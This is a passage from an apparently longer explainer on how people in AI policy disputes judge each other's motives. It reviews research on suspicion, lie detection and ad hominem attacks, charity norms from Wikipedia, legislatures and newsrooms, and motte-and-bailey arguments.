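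The wording of the offer limits what this result shows. According to Waytz and colleagues' *Supporting Information*, "accurate" meant matching what members of the other party had said about their own motives. A participant could therefore try to win by predicting that the other party would describe its motives flatteringly, without believing the description. Even so, the result suggests that people have some idea of how their opponents see themselves but don't use it unless they have a reason to. Asking people to imagine the other side's thoughts or feelings did less than the offer. The researchers asked some of another 498 Israelis to picture how a typical Palestinian thinks, or how he feels pain at the death of someone he loves. Their ratings of Palestinian motives were no different from those of people given no such instruction.

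Hughes and Stewart also measured threat, with items such as whether the other party holds too many positions of power. People who felt more threatened attributed worse motives to the other party but did not rate their own party's motives any better. Because the researchers measured the sense of threat rather than manipulating it, suspicion may be causing the sense of threat instead of the reverse. If threat does increase suspicion, people in AI policy disputes are poorly placed to judge each other's motives, because many in each camp think the other's plans would lead to deaths.

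### Overestimating self-interest

In AI policy disputes, people usually accuse their opponents of being motivated by money, and seldom by hatred. The closest experiments build on a 1998 paper by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, who argued that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021), Brick, Fillon and colleagues report preregistered replications of two of Miller and Ratner's studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons. Participants expected payment to affect others' willingness to give blood more than it affected what participants said they would do themselves, an overestimate of a little under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. They also overestimated how much being a smoker or a non-smoker shapes someone's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 standard deviations in one sample and 0.84 in the other.

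The smoking result is the closest match in this research to the charge that an investor opposes AI regulation because he owns shares. It suggests that an observer who guesses the investor's view from his stake will tend to overestimate its influence. But an investor with most of his wealth in AI companies has far more to lose than a smoker facing a ban in restaurants, and the error might be smaller or absent when so much is at risk. The replications also compared guesses with stated intentions. Some people who say they would give blood without payment will never do it, so the guesses may have been closer to what people do than to what they say they would do.

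Most AI companies that warn about danger also sell AI, and people seem to judge such mixed motives harshly. In the effect known as "tainted altruism", people approve less of conduct with both charitable and commercial motives than of conduct with purely selfish ones. *Tainted altruism*, a preregistered replication with 501 people chosen to resemble the American population, confirmed this. A company that sells AI and professes concern about its dangers could therefore attract more anger than one that only wants to make money, even if it does more for safety. This is an inference from other settings, and it concerns approval rather than beliefs about motives.

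People may also assume the worst possible motive. In an experiment in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants read short stories about characters with several possible motives, and tended to expect each character to do whatever would satisfy the worst one. Participants also expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would have preferred to behave. Because the characters were fictional, the participants' predictions could not be checked, and a reader may reasonably assume that a story mentions a bad motive for a reason.

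### Exaggerated hostility, and correcting it

Bad faith in politics often takes the form of obstruction, where people raise objections to stop something rather than to improve it. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) studied where suspicion of obstruction comes from. They described a political party taking a step that would disadvantage its rival, such as trying to make a sitting governor from the rival party disclose their taxes. Some participants imagined their own party doing this and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others imagined the rival party doing it and rated how much they disliked it themselves. Both groups answered on the same scale from 1 to 100, so Lees and Cikara could compare the guesses with the real reactions.

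In the first experiment, with 408 people, guesses about the other side's dislike were far too high, roughly equivalent to guessing 82 when the real average was 50. Replacing the party names with "Party A" and "Party B" made no significant difference. In a later experiment with 536 people, chosen to match the American population, the error was smaller but still large, equivalent to guessing about 68 when the real average was 50. People also overestimated the dislike that members of their own party would feel, though by less.

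The error appeared only in some scenarios. When a party did something to help its rival, people guessed the reaction about right. In scenarios that set men against women, women overestimated how much men would object, while men's guesses about women were not significantly off. Lees and Cikara point out that men may have understated their annoyance, which would make the women look less accurate than they were. The same doubt applies to all of the experiments, since they always measured accuracy against what people said about themselves.

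People who expected more hostility were also more likely to think that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process. Lees and Cikara tested whether correcting the first belief would change the second by showing some of 1,122 participants the other party's actual ratings. Belief in deliberate obstruction fell by about 4 points out of 100, and fell further among those whose guesses had been worst. Lees and Cikara detected no remaining effect a week later, but only 73 per cent of participants answered the follow-up, so the researchers may have missed a small one.

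Correcting people's beliefs about the other side can change their own attitudes as well as reduce their suspicion. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research among Jews and Arabs in which large majorities of both groups opposed violence, but each group underestimated the other's opposition. When Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel learned how strongly the other group opposed violence, their own opposition to it increased. An equivalent in AI policy would be to survey safety advocates and accelerationists about what they believe and show both groups the answers. If the earlier results carry over, this would reduce suspicion a little, and perhaps briefly. People who thought the other side was lying would have little reason to trust its survey answers.

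*Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* reports a learning experiment in which participants who saw one member of another group behave badly tended to expect the same from the rest of that group. They did not generalise good behaviour in the same way, though with their own group they generalised both. This makes accusations of bad faith against a whole camp especially doubtful. If one lobbyist turns out to have denied risks that he privately believed in, his opponents will probably become too suspicious of other people who oppose regulation, while one candid lobbyist will do little to improve the reputation of the rest.

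### Telling lies from truths

In research on lying, the experimenter knows who lied, so the results don't depend on what people say about their own motives. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or special aids. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths.

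Judges labelled 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the true statements as lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47/39). An impression from an executive's manner that he is lying to a Senate committee is therefore about as weak a reason for suspicion as the invented company's warning was. The judges also accepted more than half of the lies, whereas partisans are quick to suspect their opponents. Most of the liars were strangers to the judges, and people seem to trust strangers more than enemies.

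Training and experience don't seem to help much. Police officers, detectives and judges do no better than students, and people who feel sure of their verdicts are no more accurate than people who don't. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) conclude that people fail mainly because the signs of lying are faint, and less because they look for the wrong signs. They also found that judgments that someone is lying correlate strongly (0.59) with an impression that the person is incompetent. A nervous researcher testifying for the first time is therefore at a disadvantage against a practised lobbyist, whichever of them is telling the truth.

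According to Levine (2018), people who discover a lie usually do so later, through documents, witnesses, physical evidence or a confession, rather than from the liar's manner. He notes that people everywhere nonetheless believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. An accuser in AI policy would do better to compare a company's public statements with its records than to study videos of its chief executive.

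The 54 per cent figure is for detecting lies, so it doesn't cover bad faith like the sham negotiator's. There is little reason to think observers are better at detecting a hidden purpose behind true statements, since these offer even fewer clues.

### What an accusation does

Accusations of bad motive are effective at persuading audiences. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 American adults unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, each from a named researcher, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an extra sentence that attacked the study, the researcher or both. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how far average support fell compared with the same claims without an attack.

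| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| A financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A doctorate from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| A reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues expected an attack on the data to lower belief more than an attack on motives, but they found no significant difference. The conflict of interest lowered belief by 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among adults. The flaw in the study lowered it by 0.44 and 0.39, respectively. Calling the researcher badly trained or sloppy had no significant effect, although a careless scientist is also likely to be wrong.

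It was reasonable for participants to react to the conflict of interest, since they had only a paid consultant's word for what the foot powder did. Their reaction to fraud is harder to justify, because faked data in the study itself had about the same effect as faked data in an earlier paper, when it should have counted for more. Participants seem to have stopped trusting the scientist, regardless of exactly what he had done.

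This makes it tempting to attack motives in an argument about AI. Finding the flaw in a safety evaluation or an economic forecast can take an expert weeks, while pointing out who paid for it takes a sentence and may lower belief just as much. The tactic works equally well against a risk estimate from a group that a safety-minded donor supports and against a study of the costs of regulation that an AI company commissioned. Barnes and colleagues did not test what happens when the scientist replies, or how long the loss of belief lasts. They also presented the conflict of interest as fact, and an allegation from a known opponent might lower belief less.

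An accusation can also change how the two sides treat each other. In "When Disagreement Gets Ugly" (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and that people whom the experimenters led to see an opponent as biased chose more confrontational ways of dealing with him. Those who responded this way then seemed more biased themselves and less worth cooperating with. Kennedy and Pronin describe the result as a spiral. An opponent's behaviour after an accusation is therefore poor evidence for it. A safety researcher publicly called a shill may stop answering questions and start attacking his critics whether or not he was sincere.

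### When cynicism is accurate

Someone who distrusts the AI industry could accept all of these results and still object that some people really are acting for money or out of hostility. Experiments that measure conduct partly support this objection. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had football fans and supporters of political parties play games for money. Players could keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it in a way that also left the other group worse off. The results therefore don't depend on how kindly people describe their own motives. Earlier research had suggested that loyalty was the main motive in such conflicts, but Weisel and Böhm found that hatred can matter too, depending on how much enmity there is and whether the conflict is about morality. According to Hughes and Stewart's summary, hostility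 was more likely when players could hurt the other group by withholding a benefit than when they had to harm it actively.

Self-interest is also more common in some groups than in others. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, an essay on the website of the GNU software project, says that insurance brokers, estate agents, car dealers and others with something to sell are over-represented in voluntary organisations, while truck drivers and postal workers are under-represented. The essay also describes experiments by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, who gave people money to divide between a private account and a public one. The experimenters multiplied whatever went into the public account and shared it among everyone, so the group did best if everybody contributed, but each person did best by keeping their own money. Economics students were much more likely than others to keep it. A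 cynical prediction would have been more accurate for these students than the average participant's predictions about other people were in Miller and Ratner's studies.

The average error therefore depends on whom people are judging. Most of the experiments on bias concerned ordinary voters, who have little to gain from insincerity. A professional lobbyist argues for whoever pays him, so an observer who assumes that pay determines his arguments may often be right. But just as the membership rolls can't show which estate agent joined to find clients and which joined to help, figures for the AI lobby as a whole wouldn't show any one lobbyist's motives.

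Invented figures can show how much a general bias should affect a particular charge. Suppose an observer gets a strong impression of bad faith from 90 per cent of insincere opponents and, because of the biases above, from 60 per cent of sincere ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she starts with a 20 per cent probability that an ordinary opponent is insincere, the impression should raise it to 27 per cent. If the opponent belongs to a group of paid advocates, half of whom she has good reason to think insincere, it should raise the probability from 50 to 60 per cent. The bias makes her impression weak evidence, but the impression still slightly favors the charge, so she has no reason to go below her starting figure. The bias also doesn't weaken evidence that is independent of her impressions. If a leaked memo showed a company's executives calling their own safety warnings a sales pitch, the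 company could not defend itself by pointing out that people are generally too suspicious.

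## Rules of charity and rules against imputing motives

Because impressions of an opponent's motives are so unreliable, many groups that depend on argument have rules to restrain suspicion. Critical thinking textbooks teach a principle of charity, Wikipedia asks its editors to assume good faith, and legislatures bar members from questioning one another's motives. Some of these rules concern what people should believe about an opponent, while others concern only what they may say, so a person can obey them and still privately think the opponent is a fraud.

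### Two principles of charity

In everyday use, the principle of charity is the rule to read others as rational and sincere unless there is reason not to. The Ethics Centre's *The Principle of Charity*, for example, recommends assuming good intentions and giving people the benefit of the doubt. Philosophers use the same name for two narrower principles, one about what it takes to understand speech at all and the other about how to argue fairly.

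Neil Wilson named the principle of charity for understanding speech in 1959. He imagined a man who says several things about someone he calls Caesar. An interpreter who doesn't know whom the man means should pick the person of whom the most statements are true. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson applied similar reasoning to whole languages. Katharina Stevens describes the problem they wanted to solve in *Charity for Moral Reasons* (2021). An interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor her beliefs can't tell what her words mean without knowing what she believes, and can't learn what she believes without understanding her words. Davidson's solution is to assume that she is right about most things, such as that a dropped ball falls, and to use that assumption to match her words to the facts.

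This assumption doesn't settle whether anyone in a policy fight is sincere. When a lobbyist tells a Senate committee that licensing AI models would ruin small firms, the senators understand him because they share his language and thousands of background beliefs. They would understand him equally well if he thought the claim was false. A competent liar also has mostly true beliefs, including beliefs about what the senators will believe, so he fits Davidson's assumption as well as an honest witness does. Nobody could learn what words mean if people always lied, but that requires only that most ordinary talk be honest, not that a particular lobbyist be honest about a particular bill.

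The principle about arguing fairly applies where people already share a language and disagree. If an argument could plausibly mean two things, the listener should take it in the stronger sense. Its defenders disagree about how far the listener should go. The strong version, which Stevens traces to Michael Scriven, has the listener make the argument as good as possible, even if that takes a lot of reworking. Trudy Govier's moderate version has the listener assume only that people "are trying to give good reasons for claims they genuinely believe", which presumes sincerity. Stevens would have the listener also assume that the speaker's reasons would look adequate from the speaker's own view of the world, and that this view has some merit.

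Stevens defends charity on moral grounds. Anyone who enters an argument presents herself as willing to weigh the other person's reasons. If she makes no real effort to find out what they are, she is only pretending to argue, which Stevens considers a humiliating deception. On that account, the uncharitable listener is herself acting in bad faith. Stevens adds that people suffer when they notice that nobody is trying to understand them, and that decisions may then ignore their interests. She compares uncharitable listening to letting someone raise her hand in a vote and not counting her.

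Other considerations can outweigh this duty. Stevens thinks it is weaker in an openly adversarial debate, provided the participants are about equally skilled and care somewhat more about the truth than about winning. She also makes an exception for online trolls who are sloppy on purpose. But a listener can't satisfy the duty by declaring that the speaker is merely rationalising, which she calls armchair psychological analysis. The listener has to find the reasons the speaker is trying to give, whatever made him hold the view. The listener therefore assumes sincerity in order to interpret the argument, and after working out the best sense of a lobbyist's argument, can still doubt that it is his real reason.

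### Steelmanning and its relatives

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a set of rules that he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate his opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent wishes he had put it that way himself. He should then list the points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything he has learned from the opponent. Criticism should come only after these steps. Pruś and Sikora (2023) propose a stepwise procedure based on a rule by Ignatius Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits. Loyola wanted Christians to be readier to interpret a neighbour's statement favourably than to condemn it. If they could find no favourable interpretation, they were to ask the neighbour what he meant before correcting him.

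Steelmanning means building the strongest version of an opposing argument, whether or not the opponent has done so. Govier's *A New Approach to Charity* points out that it makes the same presumptions as the strong principle of charity, and it has the same weakness. Stevens's later paper, *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, calls this kind of reading "egocentric", because the listener improves the argument until it persuades her and may lose the speaker's own reasons. For example, a critic of the AI industry might hear a warning about extinction, decide that it is really a point about corporate power, which he respects, and so answer an argument that nobody made.

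Stevens contrasts this with "emic" charity, a term from anthropology, in which the listener learns how the argument looks from inside the speaker's worldview. She thinks emic charity also fails on its own. An accelerationist could explain perfectly why extinction seems likely to people at MIRI, treat the explanation as a fact about their subculture, and never ask whether they might be right. Stevens therefore recommends first understanding the reasons as the speaker sees them, then looking for what they could mean for the listener.

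The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" checks only whether a person understands the opposing view. The person writes as an opponent would, and judges try to tell the result from the work of real believers. Passing doesn't require trust, and a dishonest person might do well. The forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 could state each other's best arguments but still largely distrusted each other's analyses. People who suspect each other can still use this test and Rapoport's rules, because the opponent or the judges can check the result without first deciding who is sincere.

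### Wikipedia's assumption of good faith

Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith* asks editors to assume that other people are not deliberately trying to hurt the encyclopedia, even when their edits do. It does not ask editors to assume that those people are open about their reasons. For example, an employee who polishes the article on his firm and hides where he works may honestly think he is improving it. A Wikipedia essay, *Assume the assumption of good faith*, lists things that are not bad faith, including poor judgement, different values, and having trusted someone who was wrong.

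The assumption ends where there is "obvious evidence to the contrary", and the guideline's example is vandalism. Another Wikipedia essay, *Postulate absence of malice*, adds personal attacks, edit warring (repeatedly undoing other people's changes) and sockpuppetry (using several accounts to pose as different people). Sockpuppetry is by far the best evidence of bad faith because it is itself a deception, while sincere people also insult each other and fight over wording when they are angry.

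Even then, the guideline usually advises editors to criticise the conduct and leave out motives. An editor who accuses someone of bad faith needs "diffs", the stored records of what that person changed, and repeated accusations without clear evidence may count as personal attacks. Administrators can punish repeated violations whether or not the offender meant well, so they seldom need to determine motive. Editors assume that a person who uploads a picture intends to obey copyright law, but not that the person has obeyed it, and they may delete the picture if the uploader can't document its source.

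AI policy could adopt the copyright rule almost unchanged. A regulator can assume that a company's safety staff mean what they say and still require the test results. The rest is harder to adopt because it relies on Wikipedia's record of every edit, and companies don't publish their deliberations.

People can also misuse the guideline. In one of the first essay's examples, Bill asks whether a weak article shows a flaw in how Wikipedia selects its best articles. Steve tells him to assume good faith because nobody is trying to sabotage the site, which Bill had never suggested. Stevens, drawing on work by Claire Lockard, describes the same tactic in argument generally. Someone who answers an objection by demanding charity doesn't have to show why the objection fails, and makes the critic look mean or slow to understand. Charity also has a built-in difficulty, which Marcin Lewiński calls the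 paradox of charity. If a reader takes a company's safety plan in its strongest sense, a critic who found a hole in it seems to have misread it, but reading the critic generously makes the plan look worse, so the reader has to choose which of them gets the benefit of the doubt.

### Legislatures

In the British House of Commons, the Speaker normally intervenes when one MP accuses another of "false or unavowed motives" or of deliberate falsehood. *Use of unparliamentary language*, written evidence from the Clerk of the House in 2012, sets out these rules from Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. MPs can't get round the rules by quoting somebody else's accusation, but rephrasing sometimes works. In 1984 the Speaker stopped Tam Dalyell from asking whether a submarine commander or the prime minister was lying, so Dalyell asked which of them was telling the truth.

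MPs can make the charge openly on a "substantive motion", a formal proposal about the member's conduct that the House debates and votes on. They did so in 1963, after the war minister John Profumo admitted that he had made an untrue statement to the House. During that debate an MP started to accuse the home secretary, and the Speaker stopped him because the motion didn't cover the home secretary. The procedure requires a named person and a stated charge, and lets the House hear the answer.

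In the House of Commons of Canada's *Privilege / Reflections on a Member*, the Speaker ruled that in ordinary debate a member may call another's statement false, wrong or even spurious, so long as he doesn't allege an improper motive or say that the other member knew it was untrue. Parties get less protection than individual members. The House's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Jeanne Sauvé 1980-1984* describes a member's remark that Liberal backbenchers chose to protect their incomes instead of voting against the cabinet, which the Speaker accepted in its context. The British Clerk likewise reports that the Speaker doesn't intervene when a party is accused of hypocrisy. A charge against a party may hurt each member less, but it is vaguer and harder to answer, and people already generalise too readily from one bad opponent to the rest.

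Robert's Rules of Order, the manual many American associations use, makes a similar distinction. In the 1915 edition, members may not "arraign the motives" of a colleague, but they may condemn a measure and its consequences in strong terms. In the manual's current section on discipline, repeatedly questioning the motives of members by name is a more serious offence than straying once from the subject.

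The US Senate's Rule XIX forbids senators to attribute to one another "any conduct or motive unworthy or unbecoming a Senator". The Senate adopted those words in April 1902, about six weeks after Benjamin Tillman accused his fellow South Carolinian John McLaurin of yielding to improper influence and the two fought on the Senate floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Rule XIX Call to Order for Disorderly Language in Senate Debate* (2018), a senator who breaks the rule must sit down and may not speak again on the pending matter without the Senate's permission. The rule does not protect presidents or administration officials.

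Until 1962, a senator called to order under the rule had to sit down before the chair had decided whether he had broken it, so senators could use the rule to silence a colleague who had done nothing wrong. In 1950 the vice president told the Senate that this would apply even to a senator reciting the Lord's Prayer. In 1962 the Senate changed the rule so that the chair decides first. Engadget's *Silenced on the Senate floor, Elizabeth Warren goes to Facebook Live* describes how the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, invoked the rule in 2017 to stop Warren reading a letter critical of Jeff Sessions, a senator whom the president had nominated for attorney general. Democrats complained that McConnell had not invoked it when Ted Cruz accused him of lying. The rule also kept out evidence about Sessions's character, which the senators had to judge.

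### Newsrooms and the word "lie"

News organisations have a related problem when they report false statements, since they can't read the speaker's mind. In January 2017, NPR's Mary Louise Kelly explained that she avoided the word "lie" for Donald Trump's false claims because its dictionary definition includes an intent to deceive, which she couldn't establish. Gerard Baker, then editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, gave a similar reason that month. Their reporters could still write that a claim was false and set out the evidence against it.

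The *New York Times* put "lie" in a headline in 2016, about Trump's claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Its editor, Dean Baquet, defended the choice partly by pointing to how long Trump had kept repeating the claim. The *Washington Post*'s fact-checkers, who eventually counted more than 30,000 "false or misleading" claims from Trump's first term, first used the word in August 2018, for his denials about hush-money payments. By then his lawyer had pleaded guilty and a recording had contradicted him. The *Post* had better evidence, because Trump could hardly have been mistaken about payments he had discussed on tape, whereas someone can repeat a falsehood for years because he believes it.

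### Davis's alternative

In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack Davis argues that the rule of assuming good faith rests on a false picture of people. The rule would make sense if stated reasons were usually the real ones and the rare exceptions deserved to be excluded. Davis thinks hidden motives are everywhere, because evolution favored people who could persuade others to act in the persuader's interests, and the most persuasive lie is one the liar believes. In his view, someone who excluded everyone with a hidden agenda would have to exclude everybody, including herself.

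Davis adds that for a listener who only wants to know what is true, it hardly matters whether a false report comes from lying or from bias. If a man says that a green apple is red, his report is equally useless whether he is lying or wearing rose-colored glasses. Davis grants that the two differ in one practical way, since a biased person often gives way to a good enough argument, while a liar keeps lying until someone catches him in front of people with power over him.

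Davis recommends two ways to argue without relying on good faith. The first is to stay on the "object level", judging the arguments and treating the speaker's intentions as off topic. This keeps most of the benefits of assuming good faith without asking anyone to believe something doubtful. The second, which he calls "full-contact psychoanalysis", lets both sides also question each other's motives. He considers it difficult and thinks most people should use it only as a last resort, when an opponent keeps dodging the argument.

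As an example of what it could achieve, he describes a factory owner who wants to build on a wetland and an environmentalist who wants to stop her. The regulator has the power to protect birds but not wetlands, so the two argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. Neither cares much about the answer. If someone says so, the two can bargain over the land, and the public record about birds is more likely to be accurate.

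An accuser who takes this route should name a particular motive, because the accused can only answer "you are arguing in bad faith" by claiming to have no agenda at all, which Davis finds implausible. Suppose a critic tells an AI executive, "I think you oppose outside audits because customers would see how often your model fails." The executive can reply that she already publishes the failure rates, or she can admit the worry and propose confidential audits. A specific charge is easier to test, but being specific doesn't make it better supported. If the critic has only guessed, the executive has to disprove a claim about her own motives, and an audience may remember the claim anyway. Davis's method suits two people trying to reach a settlement much better than it suits a televised debate.

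Several readers thought Davis had missed the purpose of the rule. One replied that people in conflict tend to spiral into distrust and make too much of each other's mistakes, and that assuming good faith interrupts this. Kennedy and Pronin's experiments on escalation support this reply, which also doesn't depend on hidden motives being rare. The same reader suggested that people can change their stance towards an opponent, and keep in mind that they may have misread him, without believing anything false. Another complained that Davis attributes his own definition of "bad faith" to other people. Someone who leaves a conversation over "bad faith" may mean that her opponent is behaving badly, which he could do without a hidden motive.

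### Can trust lead people astray?

Duncan Sabien's *Truth or Dare* made a broader case for trust. He argued that people who expect exploitation put up defenses that attract more of it, while people who expect kindness tend to receive it, and he named Davis as someone who doesn't understand how high-trust groups work. Davis answered in January 2026 with *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*. He accepts that trust helps people who share a kitchen, because they are doing each other favors. But he thinks beliefs are different, and compares them to a barometer, which he relies on because its reading depends on the air pressure and not because of any exchange of favors.

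Davis fears that people who try to cooperate over beliefs will trade concessions. In his example, Jade wrongly sees 20 per cent of gray objects as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20 per cent of them as red. If each tries to see things the other's way, they end up agreeing that 20 per cent are green and 20 per cent are red. Splitting the difference would give 10 per cent of each, which is also wrong. They reach the right answer only if each refuses to take the other's word and they check a color chart. A safety advocate who exaggerates the danger of a model and an accelerationist who exaggerates the cost of regulating it could likewise accept each other's exaggerations, and both would be satisfied with the result.

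Commenters replied that reporting one's beliefs honestly is a form of cooperation, since a person in a real contest would keep what she knows to herself. One listed honest reasons disagreements last, such as evidence that is secret or would take too long to share. Another pointed out that two honest people will fail to agree if one merely suspects the other of lying, which is a strong reason for some form of charity. A third objected to treating all biased people alike, because a Ruby who says "oh, my bad" when she sees the color chart is very different from one who flies into a rage.

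Davis is right that trust can't replace checking, but his example doesn't count against charity as Stevens describes it. Jade can work out why Ruby sees red without calling her a liar and still insist on the chart.

### Whether charity rewards deceivers

The main objection to all these rules is that they help deceivers most, and the British rules suggest that this is a real problem. The Institute for Government's *Misleading parliament and correcting the parliamentary record* says the ban on accusations exists partly to keep debates from descending into them and partly because MPs have traditionally assumed one another to be honourable. But it finds no failsafe way to make an MP correct a falsehood. A substantive motion against a member of the governing party will probably fail if the government has a large majority, and the Speaker doesn't rule on whether statements are accurate.

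In July 2021, a deputy speaker ordered the Labour MP Dawn Butler out of the House of Commons for saying that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had lied repeatedly. In June 2023, the Committee of Privileges found that Johnson had deliberately misled the House about a different matter, the parties in Downing Street during the pandemic. The House punished Butler the same day but took well over a year to judge Johnson. The slower process produced findings based on documents and witnesses, which his defenders couldn't dismiss as an insult.

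Taking a deceiver's argument in its strongest sense gains him little, because people then test the strong version. He gains a lot if they take his word for things they can't check, but no version of charity in argument requires that. He can also gain time, as the employer in the sham union talks did. A deadline or a penalty for repeated delay would limit that without anyone having to prove why he was stalling.

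Stevens agrees with Govier that charity is a mistake towards people who clearly intend to deceive. Deciding who they are is difficult. If nothing could end the presumption of good faith, deceivers could exploit it forever. But if an opponent's salary or stubbornness were enough to end it, hardly anyone would receive it. The presumption should end only in response to conduct that is rare among sincere people, such as posing as several people or repeating a claim after privately admitting that it is false.

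Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 opponents are insincere, and that 30 per cent of insincere people and 1 per cent of sincere ones pose as several people. A rule that withdraws charity from anyone who does so would apply, on average, to six insincere people and fewer than one sincere person, so about 88 per cent of the people it applied to would be insincere.

The rule would still miss fourteen deceivers, so some dishonest people would benefit from charity. The group can reduce the damage by checking their claims as carefully as anyone else's. It also has to decide what justifies withdrawing charity before it knows who will be affected, and apply the same standard to its own members. For example, a safety organisation that stops trusting a trade association for concealing a donor should do the same when an ally conceals one.

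## Motte-and-bailey arguments and other evidence from a speaker's own words

An opponent's public speeches, letters and posts have dates, and anyone can check a quotation against the original. Accusers in AI policy mostly search these for claims that get stronger or weaker depending on the audience, and for claims that are plainly false.

### Shackel's castle

A claim that is bold at some times and modest at others is usually called a motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle. Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), described the castle as a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant land, the bailey, which only a ditch protects. People prefer to live in the bailey because the motte is dark and dank, but they retreat to the motte when attackers press hard and come back out when the attackers give up. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the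 bailey is a bold claim that supporters want but can't defend well, and the motte is a modest one that they can defend but don't much care about.

One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power" but defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel argues that substituting this definition turns Foucault's exciting remarks about truth into mundane remarks about institutions. Shackel thought that diagnosing such a doctrine was "invariably fatal" to it, because people could then see that it had survived only by "systematic vacillation" between the exciting claim and the mundane one.

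Scott Alexander brought the idea to a wider audience in 2014 with *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, an essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. In his version, someone makes a controversial statement, claims when challenged to have meant only something obvious, and returns to the controversial statement once the argument is over. In one example, about AI, people who are certain of a coming "singularity" defend their certainty by defining the word as a time when technology will be too different to imagine, which hardly anyone would deny. The rest of the time, he wrote, they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, a much more specific prediction that needs a lot more evidence.

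As the term spread, Shackel objected on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics to how people were using it. He said that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is not strictly a fallacy, because it is a body of claims rather than an invalid argument. He also said it is not strictly strategic equivocation, because a speaker can usually move from a bold claim to a modest one without changing the meaning of a word. The basic fallacy occurs when someone offers the arguments for the modest claim as if they supported the bold one.

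Arguing this way can involve bad faith. Suppose a campaigner says that AI will put most people out of work within two years, but supports this only with evidence that AI is changing some jobs. Unless she has confused the two claims, that evidence can't be what convinced her of the bold one. She may still believe the bold claim completely, and Shackel writes of "true believers" who advance the bailey while others defend the motte. The pattern is therefore some evidence that her stated reasons aren't her real ones, but much weaker evidence that she doesn't believe her conclusion.

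### A test in four steps

To show that an opponent is making a motte-and-bailey argument, an accuser needs evidence that the same speaker or organisation made a strong claim, retreated to a weaker one when challenged, and later returned to the strong claim without any new argument, though each of these steps has possible innocent explanations.

Suppose a trade association's website warns that a bill will destroy the AI industry, but at a hearing its director says only that the bill would raise costs for some firms. If the website belonged to a different group in the same coalition, the two groups might simply disagree, as coalition members usually do about something. Staff within one organisation can disagree too, so the accuser needs statements that the association issued as its own or that the same person made.

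The slogan may make a stronger claim than the testimony because it has to fit on a website, while a witness at a hearing has time for qualifications. If the slogan links to a report that contains the same qualifications, the association has shortened its claim for a wide audience without hiding anything. The slogan counts against the association only if readers would take the word "destroy" literally and the association does nothing to correct them.

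When a senator asks about that word and the director says he meant higher costs, the director may be clarifying a poor choice of words. He may also have changed his mind, as an honest person should when he hears a good objection. A post on the philosophy blog Branemrys adds that how well someone can defend a position depends on the person as well as the position. The director might defend only the obvious claim because he can't remember the economic study that a colleague would have cited.

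The evidence therefore lies mostly in what the speaker does afterwards. As Branemrys points out, someone who falls back to a safer position and stays there isn't using a motte and bailey, and neither is someone who returns to the bold claim and defends it properly. The association becomes suspect if it repeats in its next newsletter that the bill will destroy the industry, without new evidence or any mention of what its director conceded. Whoever wrote the newsletter may not have heard the testimony, but the accuser can send the association a transcript and see whether it repeats the claim.

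To illustrate how much the last step adds, suppose 90 per cent of insincere campaigners and 75 per cent of sincere ones make both a bold and a modest claim at some point. Finding such a pair then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a 20 per cent suspicion of insincerity to 23 per cent. If 40 per cent of insincere campaigners and 8 per cent of sincere ones go through all four steps, the ratio is 5 and the same suspicion rises to 56 per cent, still well short of the 80 per cent threshold in the earlier four-to-one example. But the accuser can publish the three statements with their dates and ask which the association stands by, without making any claim about motive.

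### One person's bold claim and another's modest one

The most common misuse of the motte-and-bailey charge is to take a bold claim from one person and a modest claim from another, assign both to a "side", and accuse the side of switching between them, although neither person has switched. Alexander's AI example has this weakness. He doesn't name any believer in the singularity who used the word in both senses, so readers can't tell whether anyone did.

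Alexander calls the motte-and-bailey the mirror image of the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentatively foolish opponent. People who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely, with one complaining that his critic has picked out the silliest member of his camp and the other replying that he is hiding behind the most sensible. Alexander's remedy is to debate specific propositions rather than vague clouds of ideas. He thinks that if it is even slightly hard to tell who is doing which, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier.

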